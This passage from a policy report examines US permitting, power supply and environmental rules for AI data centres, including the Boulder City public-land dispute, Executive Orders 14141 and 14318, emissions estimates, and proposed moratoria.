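The city, the Center for Biological Diversity and the Sierra Club appealed in July to the Interior Board of Land Appeals, a tribunal inside the department that had approved the project. On 1 September Judge David Gunter halted construction until the board decides the case. Gunter called the solar farm and the data centre "fundamentally dissimilar" and noted that no BLM document had ever analysed the environmental harms of a data centre, according to Boulder City Review's *Judge halts construction of embattled Boulder City data center on public land*. A data centre draws power from the grid rather than supplying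 it as a solar farm does. BLM had also described both builds as taking "12 to 18 months", which obscured a 50% increase from 12 months for the solar farm to 18 for the data centre.

To win a stay, the opponents also had to show that waiting would do less harm than building. Townsite argued that a delay would hurt the project's market standing and pressure the company to abandon it. Gunter gave more weight to lasting environmental damage and to the city's possible loss of $2.3 million a year in tax revenue. The judge accepted that AI infrastructure matters to the country, but found no proof that this data centre was especially important to it, as The Nevada Independent's *Judge orders pause on Boulder City data center* (2026) reported.

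A few weeks later, BLM asked a judge to set aside the approval so it could reconsider the application, according to Groetzinger. On 2 December, KPAX's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026) still described the project as disputed.

BLM may still approve the project. Ethan Blevins of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, told the Boulder City Review that BLM could supplement its study, take comments and go ahead despite local opposition. Recent court decisions support that view. Agencies won 12 of the 13 NEPA cases that courts published after the Supreme Court's 2025 *Seven County* ruling, according to NAEP, an association of environmental professionals. If BLM does the study and then approves the project, its shortcut will have delayed the developer longer than a normal review might have.

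In October 2026 the Center for Western Priorities counted 35 active cases related to data centres on public land in six western states, 29 of them pending, according to EconoTimes' *Group Counts 35 Data Center Cases on U.S. Public Land* (2026). Seventeen appeared to be applications for whole campuses, though some may overlap, and most of the rest were for roads, water pipes and power lines. One proposal covers 3,700 acres near Twin Falls, Idaho. Clearway asked in April to replace another solar application in Nevada with one for a data centre and gas plant, but later dropped the idea, according to Center for Western Priorities' *Energy developer backs off plans to build data center on federal land* (2026).

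### Getting electricity

Developers need power as well as permits. The AI Action Plan, which the White House released on the day of the executive order, has a three-part energy programme. It calls for keeping existing power plants open and using spare capacity, such as backup generators, when demand peaks. It also seeks to get more out of existing transmission lines through better equipment and grid management. Finally, it gives priority to connecting new dispatchable plants, including advanced geothermal and nuclear, and proposes changing power markets so that investors earn more from plants that keep the grid stable.

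A 1935 law lets the Energy Department order a power plant to run for up to 90 days in an emergency. In May 2025 the department used that power to stop the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan from closing, and it has renewed the order repeatedly. The plant's owner reported net costs of $80 million by the end of September 2025, which customers across much of the Midwest must cover. Michigan's attorney general and environmental groups argue that the department is using an emergency law to make long-term energy policy. The department replies that the region has too little spare capacity to lose a working plant.

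The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, has been changing the rules for connecting power plants and data centres to the grid. In July 2025 it let two grid operators in the central United States create a faster connection process for power plants that a region urgently needs. In October Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to standardise connections for new users drawing more than 20 MW. State regulators objected that they have authority over connecting customers. In December FERC ordered PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, to write clear rules for data centres built beside power plants. Under those rules, a data centre that agrees to cut its use when the grid is short of power can connect sooner, because PJM does not have to build for its full demand.

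Most of the new supply is solar and batteries, which the Action Plan does not favour. In early 2026 the government's Energy Information Administration expected developers to add 86 gigawatts (GW) of capacity that year, including about 43 GW of solar, 24 GW of batteries and only 6 GW of gas. Manufacturers of large gas turbines have enough orders to last until the end of the decade, and the nuclear restart at Three Mile Island, which received a $1 billion federal loan, will add less than 1 GW. Solar farms produce much less energy per gigawatt of capacity than gas plants, but companies can build them quickly.

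The Interior Department has slowed wind and solar projects on federal land. A July 2025 memo required Secretary Doug Burgum to approve them personally. A federal judge blocked the memo in April 2026, and Burgum said the department would appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Shouldn’t Decide Interior’s Permitting Rules, Burgum Says* (2026). The policy is hard to reconcile with the administration's argument that the country needs more power as fast as possible.

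The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). The International Energy Agency's November 2026 outlook projects growth of about 16% a year, to 1,000 TWh by 2030, under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). The extra 515 TWh equals the annual output of nearly 60 large nuclear reactors running continuously. AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the increase.

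The agency expects slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging to hold growth back. Planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the local grids can support, so developers will not build them all. Faster NEPA reviews do little to ease these limits. They help developers who build on federal land or run a power line across it, but a data centre on private land in Virginia may need no NEPA review and still wait years for a connection.

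### The case for speed and the objections

The government's case rests on competition with China. According to the Action Plan, American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid. Burgum made the case more strongly in 2025, saying that "whoever controls the manufacture of intelligence is going to control the world" (quoted in the Center for Western Priorities' *Doug Burgum wants to build data centers on public lands*, 2026, which is critical of the policy). China added about 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024, and the United States added about 50 GW. But more than four-fifths of China's additions were wind and solar, so the comparison supports building quickly more than it supports favouring dispatchable plants.

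Higher electricity bills are the most widespread objection. PJM pays power plants to be available at peak times, at a price set by auction, and utilities pass the cost on to customers. That price rose from $29 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $333 for the year beginning in June 2027. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $23 billion, nearly half the cost of the last three auctions, to existing and expected data centres.

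New demand does not always raise bills. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that, between 2019 and 2024, states where demand grew faster tended to have smaller price increases, because utilities spread the fixed costs of the grid over more sales. That works where the grid has spare capacity, and PJM now has very little.

Much therefore depends on how utilities charge their largest customers. Since July 2025 Ohio has required new data centres in one large utility's territory to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less. After the rule took effect, requests for connections fell from 30 GW to 13 GW, which suggests that many had been speculative. In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other companies signed a White House pledge to pay for the power and grid upgrades that their data centres need. The pledge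 is voluntary, so households still depend on state regulators to write such terms into binding rates.

Local consent is harder to settle with money. Boulder City's mayor, Joe Hardy, said in KUNC's *This city said no to data centers, but the feds approved* (2026), "We were not contacted by the BLM to be included in that decision." Representative Dina Titus, who represents the city in Congress, demanded public consultation on every data centre proposed for public land. The objection extends beyond environmentalists. Two writers from Nevada Policy, a free-market think tank, complained in Nevada News and Views' *Boulder City Said No. The Feds Approved It Anyway* (2026) that federal land lets a company bypass local rules while the city bears the strain on power and emergency services.

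Supporters of federal siting can reply that every town has reason to want a data centre built somewhere else, so if every town had a veto, the country could end up with too few. The argument is reasonable for the industry as a whole but weaker for any single site, as Gunter's finding about Townsite showed. It also does not justify BLM skipping consultation, which would have let the city be heard without giving it a veto.

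Public opposition to data centres appears to have grown. A Heatmap poll in September 2025 found that 44% of Americans would welcome a data centre nearby and 42% would oppose one. In a Gallup poll in March 2026, about seven in ten opposed AI data centres in their own area. The questions differed, so the true shift may be smaller. Opposition has already affected construction. The research group Data Center Watch counted $98 billion in projects that local opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. In Nevada, a legislative committee agreed in August 2026 to draft a bill for the 2027 session that would consider a statewide pause on data centres and reduce their tax breaks.

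## Governing the same supply chain for its environmental effects

For six months in 2025, President Biden's Executive Order 14141 required developers of some new AI data centres to secure new clean power. No developer signed a lease under the order before President Trump revoked it, so its terms were never tested in practice. It remains the most detailed American attempt to pursue national advantage and environmental protection in one measure.

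### Executive Order 14141 and its replacement

The order told the Defense and Energy departments to find at least three sites each, if possible, where a company could build a "frontier" data centre, meaning one able to train a model close to the state of the art. They were to favour sites where the air was not at risk of persistently failing national standards, the cancer risk from air pollution was no higher than the national average, and there were no waters close by that would require a federal permit. Officials had to apply these preferences only "as feasible and appropriate", so a site with poor air could still have been chosen because it had a power line with spare capacity.

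The winning company would have leased the land and owned the data centre on it. The lease terms in the White House text set targets for construction to start by 1 January 2026 and for the data centre to run at full capacity by the end of 2027. Before the data centre opened, the company would have had to buy enough new clean power to cover its needs hour by hour, from plants that could deliver electricity to the site. It would also have had to pay for transmission lines, the agencies' environmental reviews, eventual demolition and a market rent. "Clean" included solar, wind, nuclear, geothermal and hydroelectric power, as well as fossil-fuel plants that capture at least 90% of their carbon dioxide.

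Other lease terms supported the strategic approach. Companies had to protect their models from theft, limit investors whom officials considered a security risk, and work with the government to evaluate the models they trained. They also had to buy some American-made chips or plan to do so.

| | Executive Order 14141 | Executive Order 14318 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The main conditions apply only to leased federal sites | Benefits extend to projects on federal and private land |
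| Power | New clean power, matched hourly | Support for gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other dispatchable power, with no emissions condition |
| Siting | Preference for sites with little harm to air, water, species and neighbours | Interior and Energy pick sites after consulting industry; the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) looks for polluted land to reuse |
| Who pays | The developer pays all costs | The developer may get federal loans, grants, tax incentives or purchase agreements |
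| Environmental review | A general study of data centres, then reviews of each site | More categorical exclusions, and fewer kinds of aid that trigger NEPA |
| Air permits | EPA helps developers get permits quickly, then checks that they comply | EPA changes its rules to speed up permits |
| Local consultation | Officials seek the views of tribes, states and communities | No provision |

The two orders are more alike on speed than the table suggests. Executive Order 14141 also called for new categorical exclusions and set a goal of issuing every construction permit by the end of 2025. It told agencies to check whether their loan programmes could help. Its successor could spare some undeveloped land by steering projects to old industrial sites, though the White House text presents this as a way to build faster. The orders differ most clearly on electric power.

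### A 100 MW data centre on gas and on clean power

A data centre that draws a constant 100 MW uses 876 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. An efficient gas plant emits about 0.37 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so supplying the data centre would emit 324,000 tonnes a year, about as much as 70,000 American cars. The simpler turbines that some developers install on site emit closer to 0.55 tonnes per megawatt-hour, or 482,000 tonnes a year. In either case, if 1% of the gas leaks between the well and the plant, the warming effect over a century rises by about a tenth.

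Solar, wind and nuclear plants emit almost nothing while they run. Construction brings their emissions to roughly 13 to 43 kilograms per megawatt-hour, or 11,000 to 38,000 tonnes a year for the same data centre.

The emissions from "matched" clean power depend on whether the matching is annual or hourly. Many technology companies buy as much clean electricity over a year as they use. A 400 MW solar farm in a sunny state could produce the full 876 GWh, but mostly around midday. If it covers the data centre's needs for 40% of the hours and a gas plant covers the rest, the gas plant generates 526 GWh and emits about 194,000 tonnes, while the company can still report that it bought 100% clean power. The midday surplus replaces some gas elsewhere on the grid, which lowers net emissions, but this benefit shrinks as a region adds more solar. A 2024 Princeton study that modelled the western US grid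 found that annual matching did little to cut long-run emissions, because it mostly paid for plants that others would have built anyway. Hourly matching cut emissions but cost more.

### Estimates for the whole industry

Nobody has measured AI's total footprint, because companies do not report AI separately from their other computing. In 2025, Alex de Vries-Gao of VU Amsterdam estimated that year's footprint at 33 to 80 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 313 to 765 billion litres of water. De Vries-Gao worked out how much power the world's AI chips draw, then applied the average emissions and water use of data centres. The International Energy Agency (IEA) put emissions from the electricity used by all data centres at 180 million tonnes in 2024, about 0.5% of the world's energy-related total. It expected around 300 million tonnes in 2035, or as much as 500 million if the industry grows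 very fast.

A Cornell-led team projected in *Nature Sustainability* in 2025 that by 2030 AI servers in the United States would cause 24 to 44 million tonnes of emissions and use 731 to 1,125 billion litres of water a year. The team calculated that better locations, cleaner grids and more efficient operation could cut the emissions by about 73% and the water use by about 86%. This suggests that where and how companies build matters more than the exact number of servers.

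Water estimates vary most because researchers disagree about what to count. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres used about 66 billion litres on site in 2023 and that the power plants supplying them used about 800 billion. At those average rates, the 100 MW data centre would use about 330 million litres a year on site and 4 billion at power plants. The power plant figures include evaporation from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams, much of which would occur without the data centre.

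The same problem affects estimates for a single chatbot answer. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini model used 0.26 millilitres of water. A month earlier, the French company Mistral had reported 45 millilitres for a page of text, more than 170 times as much. Mistral counted water used across the life cycle, including hardware manufacturing, while Google left out even the water used to generate electricity. The answers also differed in length, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is more efficient.

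The IEA estimated that data centres in 2030 would need copper and silicon equal to about 2% of today's world demand, rare earths equal to more than 3%, and gallium equal to 11%. The copper would still be a large tonnage, whereas the gallium would be a small one because the world produces less than 1,000 tonnes a year. These estimates leave out environmental damage, which depends heavily on the mine.

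Manufacturing accounts for a larger share of emissions when the power is clean. Nvidia has estimated that making a board with eight H100 chips causes about 1.3 tonnes of emissions. Running those chips at full power for a year causes about 18 tonnes on gas power but 0.6 tonnes on wind or nuclear power. A regulator that counted only emissions from electricity would therefore miss most of a wind-powered board's first-year emissions.

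### Rules that require companies to measure and disclose

To address that problem, Executive Order 14141 gave the Energy Department 60 days to publish draft reporting requirements for every stage of a data centre's life, from "material extraction" to "retirement". The reports would have covered emissions from materials and construction, water use and waste heat. The deadline fell in March 2025, after the change of administration, and no such requirement took effect.

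Congress had considered a gentler bill, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, which Senator Edward Markey and others introduced in February 2024. It would have required the EPA to study AI's environmental effects and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways of measuring them. Companies could then have reported their figures voluntarily. The bill set no limits on data centres, so it is hard to argue that it would have slowed them down. It died without a vote when that Congress ended.

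Since 2024, the European Union has required operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, water use, waste heat and renewable power each year. The 100 MW threshold in Executive Order 14318 is 200 times higher. The EU publishes totals by country but keeps each site's figures confidential, so a town cannot use the system to look up a nearby data centre. Many operators missed the first round of reporting.

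Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to document their models' known or estimated energy consumption. Developers give these records to regulators on request rather than to the public, and most open-source models are exempt. Neither EU rule covers the environmental effects of mining.

### Rules that set a standard

Unlike disclosure, which leaves the decision to the company, a standard makes some choices more expensive or illegal. The Clean Cloud Act, which Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and John Fetterman introduced in 2025, would require the EPA to set an emissions limit for data centres that falls to zero by 2035. Operators would pay $20 for each tonne above the limit, and the fee would rise by $10 a year plus inflation.

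Even if the fee applied to all 324,000 tonnes from the gas-powered example, the first year's bill would be about $6.5 million, compared with more than $50 million for the data centre's electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour. The fee would hardly slow construction at first, but after ten years it would reach at least $39 million a year, which a company would have to take seriously when choosing between a gas plant and a solar farm with batteries.

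Germany has gone further than the United States by making data-centre efficiency mandatory. Its Energy Efficiency Act, as passed in 2023, requires data centres that open from July 2026 to use no more than 1.2 units of energy in total for each unit that reaches the computers, a ratio called power usage effectiveness. In the United States, Executive Order 14141 set a voluntary goal of less than 1.1 for federal sites, compared with a worldwide average of about 1.5. A well-known flaw of the ratio is that operators can improve it by evaporating more water for cooling.

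Ireland has the closest parallel to the American order's power condition. In December 2025 its energy regulator decided that large new data centres must match at least 80% of their annual electricity use with new Irish renewable power, after a grace period of up to six years. They must also have generators or batteries that can cover their demand, and the generators may burn gas. The rule is therefore easier to meet than hourly matching and cuts emissions less.

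### Tracing minerals

Security policy treats mines mainly as sources of supply and sets no standard for the harm they cause. That harm can cross borders. In 2025, Thai officials found unsafe levels of arsenic in the Kok River, downstream of suspected rare-earth mines in Myanmar.

Moving production to countries with stricter laws can reduce such damage even when that is not the aim. The Mountain Pass mine in California, which the Defense Department now partly owns, recycles most of its water and stores its waste dry instead of in ponds. But the government's investment terms do not make magnet buyers choose the cleaner mine, and its price guarantee would work the same way for a dirtier one.

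A tracing rule would make companies find out where their materials come from. The United States has tried this for a different purpose, with a 2010 law that requires listed companies to check whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups profited from mines. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has repeatedly found that many companies cannot tell. Tracing is hardest at the smelter, which mixes ore from many mines. The office reported in 2024 that the rule had not reduced violence in eastern Congo.

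This experience supports the objection that a rule for the whole AI supply chain would be too broad to enforce. A data-centre operator buys finished servers, and the gallium in them usually comes from a Chinese refinery that has no reason to share its records with an American agency. Regulators could narrow the task by starting with a few materials and placing the duty on the handful of companies that design or manufacture AI chips, which have far more influence over their suppliers than an operator does.

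Governments at the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi in December 2025 discussed a proposal by Colombia and Oman to work towards an international agreement on the sound management of minerals and metals. Many countries opposed anything that might lead to a treaty, and even a preparatory working group failed, according to the Council of the EU's *Assessment of UNEA-7*. The final text asks the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to hold dialogues and states that they do not open a new negotiation.

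### International rules on AI and the American position

The same meeting adopted the Assembly's first resolution on AI. UNEP had argued in 2024 that governments should agree on standard ways to measure AI's effects across its life cycle and require companies to disclose them. Kenya proposed a resolution along similar lines, and the EU co-sponsored it. Kenya was a founding member of the Coalition for Sustainable AI, a group of governments and companies that began at a Paris summit in February 2025, according to the coalition's *Adoption of a first multilateral resolution on AI and the environment*.

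Norway, Colombia and the EU supported wording on the full life cycle of AI systems. Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates wanted to delete it. According to IISD's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025), some delegates called the passages on water and energy too prescriptive for a fast-changing technology, while others replied that these effects were already well documented. The final text omits both the life-cycle wording and the references to AI's water and energy use.

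The remaining measures are voluntary. UNEP is to help countries exchange experience and, if it has the money, publish an information report on AI's environmental benefits, risks and impacts. The Assembly next meets in December 2027. The Council of the EU admitted that the result was less ambitious than it had hoped, but valued the resulting mandate for UNEP.

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 12 December 2025, the same day as the Pax Silica signing in Washington. The United States dissociated itself from every decision in Nairobi. IISD reported that its delegates criticised "bloated multilateralism" and "climate change theater" and objected to new mandates for UNEP. According to the Kenyan newspaper Nation, they had already chosen to "step back from negotiations" on all the texts but did not threaten to leave the Assembly.

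The United States has also resisted international commitments on AI and climate. At the Paris summit, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement calling for AI to be sustainable "for people and the planet", but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Vice President JD Vance warned there that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that Washington would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. In May 2026 the United States was one of eight countries that voted against a General Assembly resolution on states' climate obligations, which passed with 141 votes in favour, according to UN Türkiye.

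The United States objects to international authority as well as to environmental rules, so a weaker text would probably not have won its support. Other governments see no conflict between the two approaches. Norway and the EU argued for life-cycle wording in Nairobi and signed the Pax Silica Declaration a few months later.

### Stopping construction

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the strictest federal proposal in March 2026. Their bill would halt construction and upgrades of AI data centres until Congress passes a set of new laws. PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium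 Act* (2026).

The moratorium in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would cover any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", as well as sites above 20 MW that use liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kW to one rack of servers. To end the pause, Congress would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, share the industry's gains with workers, and let affected communities reject a data centre. New sites could not raise electricity bills, receive subsidies or worsen climate change.

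The climate condition, read literally, might be impossible to meet, because even the 100 MW data centre on wind power causes about 11,000 tonnes of emissions a year. The environment is only part of the bill's purpose. Most of the bill's findings quote technology executives and scientists on job losses and the danger AI could pose to humanity.

The bill's reporting section is more practical. The Energy Department would publish quarterly figures for each data centre, including its water use, energy use, noise, and greenhouse gas emissions on and off site. It could issue subpoenas and carry out inspections to check the figures. Neighbours would learn far more from them than from the EU's country totals, and Congress could pass this section without the moratorium.

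The bill also borrows export controls from the strategic approach. To keep companies from building abroad, it would ban exports of chips and servers for AI to any country without comparable laws. No country has all the required laws, so the ban would at first cut off Japan and Germany as well as China. That would go well beyond the AI Diffusion Rule, which let close allies buy freely.

States have gone further than Congress. In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused state permits for new data centres above 50 megawatts for up to a year while regulators write standards on energy, water and other effects. It was the first statewide moratorium, according to ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that large power users, including data centres, had asked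 to connect more than 12 gigawatts of demand in the state.

Some New York legislators wanted to go further than the state's moratorium. By early December, a bill with strict rules for data centres was on its way to Governor Hochul, with support from environmental advocates and many upstate residents, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026).

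Maine lawmakers approved an 18-month pause for data centres above 20 MW. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April because it made no exception for a project in Jay, a town that had struggled since its mill closed. Maine still ended its tax incentives for data centres, as Data Center Watch reported. Fourteen state legislatures have considered restrictions, but most of the pauses in force are local.

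A pause in one state may move the emissions elsewhere. Rough averages from EPA data put electricity in upstate New York at about 0.12 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, because much of it comes from dams and nuclear plants. The figure is about 0.43 in the region that includes Ohio. Moving the 100 MW data centre from upstate New York to that region would raise its emissions from about 105,000 tonnes a year to 377,000. The real difference could be smaller, since New York might burn more gas to serve a new customer. ABC11 pointed out that the largest data centres had mostly gone elsewhere even before the pause.

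### Clean power and the speed of construction

Conditions on power, unlike a pause, let construction go ahead. Their main risk is delay in connecting to the grid. American power plants that opened in 2023 had typically waited about five years after asking to connect, so a developer who started from scratch in 2025 could hardly have met Executive Order 14141's target of 2027. To avoid this delay, the order favoured sites near planned plants that already had a connection agreement but no buyer for their power. This might have worked for a few sites, but a whole industry would soon have used up such plants.

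A developer who found the terms too slow could also have built on private land, where they did not apply. Any condition that the government attaches to its own land or money has the same weakness, because it binds only companies that want that land or money.

Gas power can be brought online very quickly if the equipment is available. Elon Musk's company xAI opened its first Memphis data centre in 2024 after about four months of work, using dozens of mobile gas turbines to help power it. The speed came partly from not taking the neighbours' air quality into account. The company at first ran the turbines without air permits, arguing that they were temporary. The Southern Environmental Law Center disagreed, and people in nearby Black neighbourhoods, who already lived with heavy industrial pollution, objected to the added smog-forming gases. In July 2025 the county health department issued a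 permit for 15 turbines.

Few developers can now copy that approach because of the backlog in turbine orders. Solar panels and batteries are easier to get. In December 2024 analysts from Stripe, Paces and Scale Microgrids modelled data centres in the American Southwest that run off the grid on solar power, batteries and backup gas generators. They estimated that companies could build such systems in about two years. A system that got 44% of its energy from the sun would cost $93 per megawatt-hour, compared with $86 for gas turbines alone, and one that got 90% would cost $109.

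In the 100 MW example, the 90% system would add about $20 million a year to the power bill and avoid roughly 90% of the emissions from burning gas. It needs a large area of flat, sunny land, which rules it out near Northern Virginia or New York. Where that land exists, a clean-power condition need not delay a developer, and meeting it may be faster than waiting for a gas turbine.
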